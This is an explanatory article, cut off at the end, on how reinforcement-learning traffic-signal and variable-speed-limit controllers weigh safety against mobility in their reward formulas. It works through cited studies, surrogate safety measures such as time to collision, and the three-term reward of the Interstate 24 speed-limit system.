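# Balancing safety and mobility in the rewards of traffic-control agents

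## What is a traffic controller rewarded for, and when do safety and mobility conflict?

A traffic-control agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error to set traffic signals or highway speed limits. It uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program receives a numerical score, called the reward, after each decision. Over many thousands of repetitions, it settles on the decisions that earn the most reward. Engineers write the reward formula, and most want it to cover both safety, meaning fewer crashes and near misses, and mobility, meaning how quickly and freely traffic moves. They measure mobility by delay, queue length, speed or throughput (the number of vehicles that get through). Safety and mobility often conflict, though less often than one might expect.

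### A single intersection

Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, use about the simplest case there is, a single simulated four-way intersection. Each approach has a left-turn lane and a shared lane for through traffic and right turns. A signal *phase* is a set of movements that get a green light together, and there are four here: north-south left turns, north-south through and right turns, and the same pair for east-west. Every 5 seconds, the learning program, called the *agent*, receives a description of the traffic, called the *state*. The state includes which phase is green, whether that phase has run for its minimum time, and the density and queue on each lane. The agent then picks a phase, which is its *action*. All other movements get a red light, after 2 seconds of yellow that the simulator inserts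 automatically. The agent then receives its *reward*, observes the new state and chooses again. The rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes is its *policy*.

Strictly speaking, the state is the whole traffic situation, but sensors detect only part of it. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) train one agent to run eight signals along a campus road in Charlotte, North Carolina. The agent detects vehicles only within 10 to 15 metres of each signal.

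A good decision at a signal often looks bad at first. Changing the phase costs a few seconds in which hardly anybody moves, and the benefit comes later, as the waiting line drains. So training does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step the reward lies in the future. Suppose that switching the green to a side street brings a reward of −3 now and +1 in each of the next five steps, while keeping the current phase brings 0 throughout. With γ = 0.99, switching is worth about +1.85, so the agent should switch. With γ = 0.5, it is worth about −2.03, so the agent should keep the current phase. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an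 Isolated Intersection* (2026) uses 0.99 because earlier signal controllers had worked with it, and Poudel and colleagues use the same value. With 5-second steps and γ = 0.99, a reward five minutes away keeps 55% of its value.

With two objectives, the usual reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

Here $r_s$ is a safety term and $r_m$ is a mobility term. A *reward term* is a component of the reward that represents one objective. For example, $r_s$ might be minus the number of near misses in the last step, and $r_m$ minus the number of queued vehicles. The designer picks the weights $w_s$ and $w_m$. Combining several objectives into one number, by this method or another, is called *scalarisation*. Zhao and colleagues note that most multi-objective signal controllers do this and that these controllers often need extensive tuning, since the weights help determine which policy earns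 the highest return.

Many signal controllers have no safety term in their reward. The reward in *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* is +1 when throughput rises and −1 when it falls. Leaving safety out of the reward is less risky when designers provide basic protection elsewhere. In *CROSS* (2026), the agent chooses only among phases whose movements cannot collide. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) imposes a fixed 5-second clearance at every phase change, regardless of what the agent has learned. Such constraints give the agent little influence over the worst collisions, which leaves a safety term to address hard braking, rear-end risk and drivers who run red lights.

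### A stretch of highway

The other control task is the *variable speed limit*, a posted highway limit that changes with traffic conditions. Its main safety purpose is to slow drivers down before they reach the tail of a queue. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) places one agent at each overhead sign. Each agent reads the average speed and the occupancy (how much of the time a vehicle covers the detector) at its own location and at the next one upstream, plus the limit just set for the next sign downstream. It then posts 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for Interstate 24 near Nashville, and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (2025) describes its deployment on the road. *Optimal Speed Limit Control for Network Mobility and Safety* (Afifah and Guo, 2025) uses a small road network. Its agent observes how full every link is, because drivers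 who meet a lower limit on one road may take another, and it can set any limit within a range.

A speed-limit agent has much less control over traffic than a signal agent, because nearly everyone stops at a red light. Zhang and colleagues expected low compliance with the posted limit on the road they had in mind, so they assumed in training that 5% of drivers would obey it.

Engineers train both kinds of agent in a traffic simulator. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, which nobody would allow on a real road, and training it there would take too long. Poudel and colleagues used 6 million simulated seconds, or about 69 days of traffic, to train their eight signals. However, the agent learns to respond to simulated drivers, who may behave differently from real ones.

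Long highways and city grids have many signs and signals, so many agents may learn at once. Each agent's environment includes the others and keeps changing as they learn, so an action that used to earn a high reward can stop doing so when a neighbour behaves differently. It is also hard to work out whose action earned a given reward. And an agent that maximises only its own reward may clear its queue by pushing the traffic onto a neighbour. One remedy is a common reward. The nine signals in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* learn from the sum of their local rewards, and *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) gives every speed-limit agent and ramp signal the same reward, a weighted sum of safety, efficiency, ramp queues and smoothness of control. A shared reward removes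 the incentive to offload queues but makes it harder to tell whose action earned it. Zhang and colleagues keep the rewards local. During training, a second neural network that covers all the agents estimates the return and steers them towards cooperation; afterwards, each agent acts on its local information.

### Where the objectives pull apart

At a signal, safety and mobility conflict most plainly over the seconds when nobody has a green light. Yellow warns drivers that the right of way is about to change, and the red clearance interval that follows gives vehicles already in the intersection time to leave before the next phase starts. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* notes that this interval reduces the green time available to other phases. In a 90-second cycle with four phases, each ending in 4 seconds of yellow and 1 second of red clearance, the changes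 use about 20 seconds and leave 70 for traffic. Adding one second of clearance to each phase leaves 66.

A longer red clearance adds little delay at night but much more at rush hour, when the intersection is busier. *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023) reproduces Tarnoff's calculation of how delay changes when red clearance grows from 0.5 to 5 seconds. At a four-phase signal running at half its capacity, delay rises from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds per vehicle, which few drivers would notice. At 90% of capacity, it rises from 6.8 to 13.1 seconds, and at an eight-phase signal from 30.0 to 45.6.

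The safety benefit of these extra seconds is less certain. Cesme and colleagues describe one study of 14 intersections where agencies had lengthened the red clearance by 1.1 seconds on average and total crashes were 20.2% lower. In another, from Minneapolis, the crash types that red clearance was most likely to affect rose by about 30% after agencies introduced it. A longer yellow can clearly reduce safety. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a yellow that is too short catches drivers who cannot stop, while one that is too long encourages drivers to treat it as extra green and run the red on purpose. Shortening a yellow that is too long therefore serves both safety and mobility.

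The trade-off between safety and mobility also depends on traffic at left turns. A protected left turn has its own green arrow, with oncoming traffic held at red. A permitted one lets drivers turn through gaps in the oncoming stream, which wastes less green time but causes more crashes. *Evaluating Permitted/Protected Versus Protected Left-turn Signals in Louisiana* (Thapa, Asaduzzaman and Abedi, 2022) found that signals combining the two had almost twice as many left-turn crashes a year as signals with protected turns only. The two types were at different intersections, and agencies choose the signal type partly by speed, volume and crash record, so the signal may not explain the whole gap. Average delay was 50.69 seconds per vehicle with protected turns only and 46.04 with the combination. The difference was statistically significant only in the morning peak, so the safer signal did not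 clearly increase delay in the afternoon peak or off-peak.

On a highway, caution means driving more slowly. A driver who obeys a limit of 50 mph instead of 70 needs about 21 more seconds for each mile. If there is a standing queue ahead, the driver loses little or no time overall, because they would have spent those seconds waiting in it. If the queue has already cleared, the lower limit only delays them. Zhang and colleagues see this problem in many rule-based systems, which react to congestion late and then also lift the limit late, so drivers are still held back after the queue has gone.

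### Where they agree

Sometimes a single change improves both safety and mobility. When traffic at a highway bottleneck breaks down into stop-and-go, fewer vehicles get through per hour than just before the breakdown, which traffic engineers call the capacity drop. A lower speed limit upstream can prevent this by slightly reducing the flow of vehicles into the bottleneck, so drivers brake less hard and arrive sooner. Simulation studies have produced this result, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it requires high compliance with the limit and that field evidence for better mobility is still incomplete.

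Results on real roads are mixed, as one would expect if safety and mobility conflict only some of the time. On Interstate 95 in Virginia, a system lowers the speed limit ahead of predicted congestion. *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026), from the U.S. Department of Transportation, reports that the rate of fatal and injury crashes there fell 22% compared with the same months a year earlier. Around St. Louis, according to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, variable limits cut crashes by 8% but relieved congestion less than the public and the agencies had hoped. Some other places removed their variable speed limit signs.

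Safety and mobility can also improve together under learned controllers. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) studies intersections shared by robot vehicles and human drivers. The reward penalises leaving queues waiting too long and conflicts between vehicles. Conflict rates fell by up to 86%, and average waits were 11 to 40% shorter than under one earlier controller and 20 to 53% shorter than under another. The paper attributes the shorter waits to the safety and fairness terms. This is plausible because a blocked intersection delays everyone, but comparing different controllers cannot isolate the effect of a reward term.

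Whether safety and mobility conflict depends as much on the actions available to the agent as on the traffic. Suppose cars are queued on a side street while a fast group on the main road is 50 metres from the stop line. Changing the light now shortens the queue but causes hard braking, so it improves the mobility term of the reward and worsens the safety term. Ten seconds later the group has passed, and the same change improves mobility without affecting safety. An agent that can wait ten seconds therefore faces little conflict, but one on a fixed cycle may have to make the group brake or keep the side street waiting for another cycle.

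### Real trade-offs and poor policies

*Influence of Routing and Speed Limits on Optimal Solutions* (2026) formally defines objectives as conflicting when no single control is best for all of them. A control is Pareto optimal if no other control can improve one objective without making another worse. The *Pareto front* is the set of Pareto-optimal policies. Four invented policies for one intersection illustrate this.

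| Policy | Near misses per hour | Average delay per vehicle | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 52 s | Yes |
| B | 7 | 41 s | Yes |
| C | 12 | 35 s | Yes |
| D | 9 | 48 s | No: B is better on both |

Choosing between A, B and C involves a trade-off between safety and mobility. Switching from A to B saves 11 seconds per vehicle but adds three near misses an hour, and better training can't remove that trade-off unless it finds a policy that is not yet in the table. An engineer who switches from D to B, however, gives up neither safety nor mobility. But someone who had compared D only with A would see that A has fewer near misses and more delay, and might well conclude that improving safety at this intersection requires 4 more seconds of delay per vehicle.

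Afifah and Guo improve their safety measure by 3.84% and total travel time by 33.2% compared with a network without variable speed limits. Because both measures improved, the uncontrolled network, like D, was not on the Pareto front. The result doesn't show whether the new policy is on the front, or how much travel time would have to increase to improve safety by another few per cent.

On the campus road in Charlotte, most of the delay that seemed to come from protecting pedestrians came from the fixed timing plan. Seven of the road's eight signals guard crosswalks between intersections. When Poudel and colleagues simulated those crosswalks without signals, drivers and pedestrians had to negotiate, with up to 28.1 conflicts on average at high volumes. Fixed-time signals gave pedestrians a protected crossing, but at twice the observed demand the average wait was 6.0 seconds for a pedestrian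 and 42.6 for a vehicle, well above the waits without signals. The trained agent kept the protected crossings and cut the waits to 2.0 and 20.5 seconds. Pedestrians waited about as long as they had without signals, and vehicles waited about 20% less than they had without signals.

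## How are safety and mobility turned into reward terms?

A reward term must be a number that the simulator can compute after every decision, usually every few seconds. Mobility is easy to measure this often because vehicles are always waiting, queueing or passing through. Crashes are so rare that designers usually replace them with more frequent events, such as near misses, and this substitution causes most of the difficulty in writing a safety term.

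### Mobility terms

Most signal controllers use one or more of these five terms.

| Term | Reward in one step | Unit | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | $-\sum_i w_i$ | seconds | Serve vehicles that have waited long |
| Queue length | $-\sum_l q_l$ | vehicles | Empty the longest lines |
| Pressure | $-\lvert \sum_{in} x - \sum_{out} x \rvert$ | vehicles | Release traffic only where there is room ahead |
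| Throughput | $+n$ | vehicles | Keep dense streams flowing |
| Speed | $+\frac{1}{M}\sum_i v_i$ | metres per second | Avoid stopping vehicles that are moving |

Here $w_i$ is how long vehicle $i$ has waited, $q_l$ is the number of stopped vehicles in lane $l$, $x$ is the number of vehicles on a road into or out of the intersection, $n$ is the number of vehicles that got through the intersection during the step, and $v_i$ is the speed of vehicle $i$, one of the $M$ vehicles nearby.

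Penalties based on waiting time and queue length treat a lone car on a side street very differently. If the simulator computes the reward once a second and we ignore discounting, the queue penalty adds up to 100 for either ten cars that each wait 10 seconds or one car that waits 100. The waiting-time penalty adds up to 550 for the ten cars and 5,050 for the single car, because each further second a car waits adds more to the penalty than the last. An agent trained on queue length can therefore leave one driver at a red light almost indefinitely with little penalty.

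Designers also define waiting differently. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026), which trains merging vehicles, penalises the time that vehicles spend below a minimum speed. *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a signal in Melbourne and adds one "user-second" of delay for every second that a vehicle moves at less than 5 km/h or a pedestrian at less than 0.1 km/h. This gives a pedestrian, a car and a full bus equal weight.

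Pressure is the absolute difference between the number of vehicles waiting to enter an intersection and the number already on the roads ahead. With 12 vehicles waiting and 4 ahead, the pressure is 8. Letting three through leaves 9 waiting and 7 ahead, so the pressure falls to 2 and the reward rises. If 12 vehicles were already ahead, letting three through would leave 9 and 15, raising the pressure from 0 to 6. Unlike queue length at a single intersection, this term discourages the agent from sending more vehicles onto a full road. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026) object that pressure rewards favour throughput and ignore everything else.

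Throughput is a weak guide in light traffic, when any sensible timing plan gets everyone through. In heavy traffic it favours long queues over short ones, because long queues use the whole green while short ones run out halfway through. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) therefore combines a throughput reward with penalties for queues and waiting. It also rescales the waiting time with a constant, since waiting in seconds can easily be much larger than a count of vehicles.

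Such scaling can change what the agent cares about. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) uses

$$r = -0.7\min\left(\frac{W}{200},1\right) + 0.2\min\left(\frac{v}{20},1\right) - 0.1\min\left(\frac{F}{100},1\right)$$

where $W$ is average waiting time in seconds, $v$ is average speed in metres per second and $F$ is fuel in millilitres. The caps keep each term between 0 and 1, but they also mean that an average wait of 300 seconds costs no more than one of 200. And the paper's description divides fuel by 50, while its formula divides by 100, so a given amount of fuel below the caps costs half as much as the description implies.

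### Safety terms

Safety terms start from a surrogate safety measure, a quantity used as a proxy for crashes. Some of the formulas below define only the measure, which needs a threshold or another function to become a reward.

| Measure or term | Formula | Unit | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | $d/(v_F - v_L)$ | seconds | Avoid making drivers close in fast on the car ahead |
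| Post-encroachment time (PET) | $t_{arrive} - t_{leave}$ | seconds | Separate road users whose paths cross |
| Conflict count | $-N(\text{TTC} < \tau)$ | conflicts | Have fewer close encounters |
| Predicted crash risk | $-\sum_i P_i H_i$ | expected injuries or dollars | Avoid the most dangerous encounters first |
| Speed variation | $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2$ | (metres per second)² | Keep vehicles at similar speeds |
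| Collision or rule penalty | $-cN$ | points | Avoid the event itself |

Time to collision (TTC) is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or course. When a follower is closing on a leader, it is $d/(v_F - v_L)$, where $d$ is the gap between them and $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader. A driver doing 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car doing 5, has a TTC of 2 seconds. Studies differ on whether that is a conflict. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of tests for signal controllers, counts conflicts below 1.5 seconds, while Mirbakhsh and Azizi (2024), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement*, use a threshold of 3 seconds.

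TTC doesn't capture the danger of following closely at the same speed. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second only 5 metres apart have no finite TTC, because the gap isn't closing, yet the second driver could hardly react if the first braked hard. To avoid dividing by zero in such cases, *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) replaces a zero or negative closing speed with a tiny positive number. This produces a very large TTC, so the situation looks safe.

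Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths better. If a turning car leaves a crosswalk at 12.0 seconds and a pedestrian reaches the same spot at 13.5, the PET is 1.5 seconds. The simulator can compute it only after the second road user arrives, so the reward may come later than the decision that caused the encounter. Many signal controllers use TTC alone. *Sim2Signal*, for example, covers only rear-end conflicts, on the grounds that signal control induces these, so it leaves out conflicts between turning cars and pedestrians.

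A conflict count also treats a TTC of 0.2 seconds like one of 1.4. In a second Melbourne study, Chan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)*, instead estimate how likely each encounter is to injure someone badly. They take the probability of a crash as

$$P = e^{-\text{TTC}/0.5}$$

and, if a car does hit a pedestrian, the probability of a serious or fatal injury as

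$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -6.190 + 0.078v + 0.038a$$

where $v$ is the impact speed in km/h and $a$ is the pedestrian's age. For a 46-year-old, $H$ is about 11% at 30 km/h and 37% at 50 km/h. An encounter at 50 km/h with a TTC of 0.5 seconds then has a 13.5% chance of serious injury, about 25 times the chance at 30 km/h with a TTC of 1.5 seconds. A count with a threshold of 2 seconds would treat the two alike. The 0.5 in the crash formula comes from a typical driver's reaction time and not from crash records, so these probabilities are better at ranking encounters than at predicting injuries.

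Chan and colleagues convert the risk into dollars using official Australian values, such as about $7.8 million for a death on an urban road. This puts safety in a unit that economists also use for time, but the values are extremely uneven, because many signal cycles cost little and an occasional one costs a great deal. A neural network trained to predict the cost of each cycle could not learn such values well. The researchers then had it predict only whether the cost would exceed a threshold, $100 for pedestrians and $500 for vehicles. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for pedestrians and 0.59 for vehicles.

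Other designers fit a crash-prediction model to past crashes and use its output as the safety term. Mirbakhsh and Azizi point out that such models depend on police reports, which miss some crashes, and can't be fitted until enough crashes have happened.

Measuring speed variation requires only speed detectors, but the variation is zero when every vehicle is standing still, so an agent rewarded only for keeping it low could get a perfect score by causing a total jam. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Optimization* (2026) includes a related term for stop-and-go driving near a lane closure, along with terms for merging conflicts and how far the queue spills back. In simulation, its best policy raised car throughput by 24.6% and shortened the longest queue by 39.1% compared with default timing. A long queue near a lane closure is itself a hazard, so it is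 plausible that these safety terms helped traffic flow.

### A rare penalty or a frequent signal

The most direct safety term is a large penalty for every collision, but an agent learns very little from it. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), which trains automated cars, deducts 50 points per collision.

Suppose that a crash follows one decision in 100,000, and that one way of changing the light is 10% more dangerous than another. Detecting that difference from crashes alone would take about 160 million trials of each (at 5% significance and 80% power). Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 5,000 would not reduce that number, because it magnifies the random variation as much as the difference. If the reward instead penalizes near misses, which follow, say, one decision in 100, about 160,000 trials of each are enough to detect a 10% difference in near misses.

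*Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Control for Traffic Safety and Efficiency Optimization* (2024) uses time to collision (TTC) to count conflicts, or near misses, at a simulated intersection in Changsha, China. It reports about one conflict for every two automated cars under its trained controller.

A collision penalty for signal agents may never take effect, because SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, turns would-be crashes at junctions into emergency stops. *Sim2Signal* therefore logs collisions but gives them a weight of zero, and penalises near misses instead.

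Some designers combine a fixed penalty for a collision with a continuous penalty that rises with the danger. *BAP-SRL* (2026) does this to train a self-driving car, and the continuous penalty gives the agent information before anything has gone wrong. However, a generous threshold such as 5 seconds counts ordinary drivers approaching the back of a queue as dangerous, and an agent that tries to eliminate those encounters sacrifices mobility for little or no gain in safety. Also, only road data can show whether fewer near misses mean fewer crashes.

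### What a safety term costs in mobility

*Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections* (Gong et al., 2020) describes its signal controller as the first adaptive one to optimise safety successfully. Gong and colleagues built a simulated intersection from real traffic data and took the safety term from a real-time crash-prediction model. The trained controller improved both safety and efficiency compared with the timing plan that the local authority was using.

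The safety term may still have reduced efficiency, and this comparison would not reveal it if the field timing was poor, like policy D in the earlier table. A fairer baseline is a controller trained in the same way without the safety term. According to Mirbakhsh and Azizi, Gong and colleagues made that comparison and found much better safety and slightly worse efficiency.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues quantified the same comparison in *Accident Analysis and Prevention* in 2024. At a simulated intersection in Changsha, they tested a reward that combines conflicts, waiting time and carbon emissions. Conflicts fell by more than 16% and emissions by 4%. Waiting time fell by 18% compared with a conventional adaptive signal, but rose by 0.64% compared with a learning agent rewarded only for efficiency, which adds about a fifth of a second to a 30-second wait. Mirbakhsh and Azizi use the same three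 rewards and report the same figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

So conflicts at this intersection fell sharply with almost no loss of mobility. One likely reason, given earlier, is that an agent free to wait a few seconds seldom has to make anyone brake hard. Waiting might help less at a saturated intersection, although the controller in Changsha did best on all three objectives when demand was high.

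An agent can also be trained mainly for safety. The U.S. DOT's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) summarises a simulation study of two intersections in British Columbia. Signals trained to reduce crash risk cut it by 43 to 45% when half of the vehicles transmitted data.

Leaving safety out of the reward can do harm, though the evidence is noisy. In their second Melbourne study, Chan and colleagues trained an agent on delay alone and compared it with an actuated signal, which extends the green while detectors register approaching vehicles. Over 20 simulated rush hours, the agent reduced delay by 11.3% for pedestrians and about 8% for vehicles, but the estimated cost of near misses was 20.6% higher for pedestrians and eight times as high for vehicles. The 95% margin of error on the vehicle near-miss figure was larger than the figure itself, so a few extreme encounters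 may account for most of the rise.

### Checking a safety term against a separate measure

If researchers judge safety by the same quantity that they put in the reward, an improvement shows that training worked. It says much less about whether the road became safer. Islam and Li's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* has this problem. Its agents control robot vehicles at intersections without signals. Within 30 metres of an intersection, each robot vehicle chooses Stop or Go, and its choice also holds back or releases the human drivers behind it. The basic reward is

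$$r = r_{ego} - 0.2\,r_{parity} - 0.5\,r_{threat}$$

The first term, $r_{ego}$, rewards clearing the vehicle's own queue. It depends on how long that queue has waited, and it is positive for Go and negative for Stop. The parity penalty is the variance of queue lengths across the eight approaches, and it discourages the vehicle from neglecting any one approach. The threat penalty applies only to Go. It is the number of vehicles about to enter on conflicting paths, divided by five and capped at 1. If a Go is unsafe, a built-in safety mechanism overrides it and the agent loses another point.

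Suppose $r_{ego}$ is the queue's waiting time, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a plus sign for Go and a minus sign for Stop. With a wait of 0.4 and three vehicles about to cross, the threat score is 0.6. Leaving out the parity penalty, which is the same for both actions, an overridden Go earns 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.9 and Stop earns −0.4, so the agent should stop. With a wait of 0.9, an overridden Go earns −0.4 and Stop earns −0.9. The agent then earns more by attempting the unsafe move, since the mechanism will stop the vehicle anyway. Under this assumption, the penalty of 1 is too small to deter an agent whose queue has waited long enough.

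Islam and Li simulated 18 real intersections in Colorado Springs, with robot vehicles making up 40 to 90% of traffic and 10 runs for each share. They compared their controller with human drivers at ordinary signals and with an earlier learned controller by Wang and colleagues that had no fairness term. Waits under the new controller were shorter than with signals by 1.4 seconds per vehicle at a 40% share and 3.4 seconds at 90%. With signals, at least one approach had average waits above a minute for the whole 500 seconds of measurement. At a 90% share, the longest such spell was 375 seconds under the earlier controller and 140 seconds under the new one.

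The safety results depend heavily on the share of robot vehicles. At 40%, the conflict rate was 15.69%, hardly better than the earlier controller's 16.52%. At 90%, it was 2.85%, compared with 20.58% for the earlier controller, the 86% reduction mentioned earlier. But the conflict rate is the percentage of Go actions that the safety mechanism overrode, and the reward subtracts 1 point for each of those actions. The agents clearly learned to attempt fewer unsafe moves, but a separate measure, such as PET between vehicles on crossing paths, would be needed to show that the vehicles also kept further apart.

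The jaywalking study by Chan and colleagues measures safety separately from delay, by counting jaywalkers. The reward after each signal cycle is minus the sum of total delay and the number of jaywalkers, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values so far. The study simulates a real intersection in Melbourne where 14% of pedestrians cross on red immediately, 36% wait for a gap in traffic and 50% never cross on red. Those waiting for a gap accept a 2-second one 6% of the time and one of 5 seconds or more 75% of the time, and they become less patient as they wait. The reward does not include near misses, but the researchers computed their cost afterwards from the paths of vehicles and pedestrians.

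| Simulated hour | Jaywalkers, actuated signal | Jaywalkers, delay-only reward | Jaywalkers, delay and jaywalking reward | Pedestrian near-miss cost, actuated signal | Pedestrian near-miss cost, delay and jaywalking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 194 | 85 | 78 | $482 | $421 |
| Off-peak | 120 | 64 | 60 | $160 | $182 |
| Crowd arriving | 149 | 66 | 64 | $599 | $552 |
| Crowd leaving | 137 | 68 | 68 | $331 | $372 |

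The agent reduced jaywalking, which was included in its reward, by half or more in every scenario. The cost of pedestrian near misses fell in two scenarios and rose in the other two, but all four changes were smaller than their standard errors, even though each figure is an average over 500 simulated hours. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pedestrians were any safer.

The jaywalking term also did very little. The full reward reduced the number of jaywalkers in the peak hour by 116, and the delay term alone reduced it by 109. Pedestrians in this simulation cross on red largely because they are impatient, so an agent that shortens their wait also reduces jaywalking. Adding a second term that mostly measures the same thing as the first changes the policy much less than one would expect from the formula.

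### Can one term serve several aims?

If terms overlap this much, perhaps a single well-chosen one would do. Mundane and colleagues propose rewarding momentum, meaning mass times speed, averaged over the $M$ vehicles near the intersection:

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i v_i$$

One paper argues that keeping vehicles moving improves efficiency, stability and emissions together, so nobody has to choose weights for them. In its main experiment every vehicle has a mass of 1, so the reward equals the average speed. The paper compares four rewards by training otherwise identical agents at one simulated intersection, with three runs per reward.

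| Reward | Waiting time | Queue | Vehicles through | Travel time | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus waiting time | 320.1 s | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 s | 28.4 kg |
| Minus queue length | 9.3 s | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 s | 16.8 kg |
| Fall in waiting time since the last step | 4.4 s | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 s | 16.2 kg |
| Momentum | 16.7 s | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 s | 14.3 kg |

The agent penalised for waiting time produced by far the longest waits, so a sensible reward formula does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended behaviour. Rewarding the change in waiting time worked far better here than penalising its level. The penalised agent also had the shortest average travel time, probably because the average covers only completed trips and most of the vehicles stuck in its queues never finished theirs.

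The results for the momentum reward support part of the claim. It produced the lowest emissions, although it does not include them, and shorter travel times than the queue reward or the reward for reducing waiting time. Its advantage in queue length was well within the variation between runs. The average wait was nearly four times as long as with the waiting-time reward. This fits the formula, because a stopped car contributes zero to average speed whether it has waited 5 seconds or 5 minutes.

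The weights also return when vehicles differ in mass. In a second experiment, Mundane and colleagues use real masses of 1,500 kg for a car, 12,000 kg for a bus and 200 kg for a motorcycle. Slowing one bus then counts as much as slowing eight cars, whether or not anyone is on board, and a motorcycle counts for about an eighth of a car. These weights come from physics rather than an engineer's choice, but they still determine which vehicles get the green light. Emissions in that experiment were only 2% lower than with the reward based on change in waiting time, and the variation between results was many times larger than that difference.

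The momentum reward has not been shown to improve safety. Mundane and colleagues did not optimise for safety and reported no measure of it. They tested the reward at one isolated intersection with two phases, north-south and east-west, so drivers turning left had no phase of their own. Smoother traffic may well reduce hard braking, but the reward also rises when a driver speeds up to catch the end of the green, because that raises the average speed.

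## How does a three-term reward work in a highway speed-limit controller?

The speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 grew out of MARVEL, a system that Zhang and colleagues developed in simulation and published in *IEEE Access* in 2024. Each overhead sign is an agent, and after every decision it receives

$$r = 0.2\,r_a + 0.5\,r_m + 0.3\,r_s$$

In congestion, the adaptability term $r_a$ penalises a sign for posting any limit but the lowest. The mobility term $r_m$ rises with the speed of traffic, and the safety term $r_s$ compares the sign's limit with the limit at the next sign downstream. Mobility has the largest weight, but in most decisions the other two terms have far more influence.

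### What a sign observes and when it decides

Each sign receives only the limit just chosen downstream and the one-minute average speed and occupancy at its own detector and the next one upstream. An earlier version also used volume, the number of passing vehicles, but Zhang and colleagues dropped it after tests suggested it was uninformative and could mislead the agents. One likely reason is that the same number of vehicles can pass in light, fast traffic and in a slow, dense queue.

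All the signs use the same neural network, so what the network learns from one sign's experience applies to all of them. Sharing the network also lets engineers add signs without retraining. Zhang and colleagues trained the network with 8 signs on a simulated 7-mile stretch and then ran it with 34 signs on 17 miles.

Each sign chooses one of five limits, and the signs choose in order, starting with the most downstream, because of the step-down rule. This US rule lets consecutive signs leading into slow traffic lower the limit by at most 10 mph each. According to the paper on the Interstate 24 deployment, consecutive signs may show 70, 60 and 50, but not 70, 50 and 30. The rule doesn't restrict increases, so a sign showing 70 may follow one showing 30.

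The signs choose their limits one at a time, starting with the most downstream sign. Each sign passes its limit to the sign behind it, which then doesn't have to predict the downstream limit when choosing its own. The limits appear on the road only after every sign has chosen. The most downstream sign has no sign ahead of it, so it receives 70 as a default.

A queue also grows upstream, so the warning travels in the same direction as the queue's tail. With signs half a mile apart, a driver approaching a queue can see a 60 mph sign a mile and a half before the first 30 mph sign.

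### The three terms

The adaptability term is

$$r_a = \begin{cases} -10 & \text{if } v \le 35 \text{ and } a \ne 30 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the average speed at the sign's detector and $a$ is the limit it posts, both in mph. Drivers crawling past a sign that says 70 may stop trusting the signs, and this term discourages that. However, it has a sharp edge. At 35 mph, a sign loses 10 points for posting either 40 or 70. At 36 mph, it can post 70 at no cost.

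The safety term rewards or penalises the difference between a sign's limit $a$ and the limit $a_d$ at the next sign downstream:

$$r_s = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } (a_d, a) \text{ is } (40,50),\ (50,60),\ (60,70) \text{ or } (70,70) \\ -2\,\dfrac{a-a_d}{10} & \text{if } a > a_d + 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is a positive bonus. The penalty is 4 points for a gap of 20 mph, 6 for a gap of 30 and 8 for a gap of 40. The most downstream sign always gets zero.

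The bonus goes only to the highest limit that the step-down rule allows. If the next sign shows 40, posting either 40 or 50 complies with the rule, but only 50 earns the bonus. The safety term therefore pushes limits up as well as down. On a clear road where every sign shows 70, a sign that switches to 60 complies with the rule but loses the bonus.

The mobility term is

$$r_m = \frac{e^{\min(v,70)/70}-1}{e-1}$$

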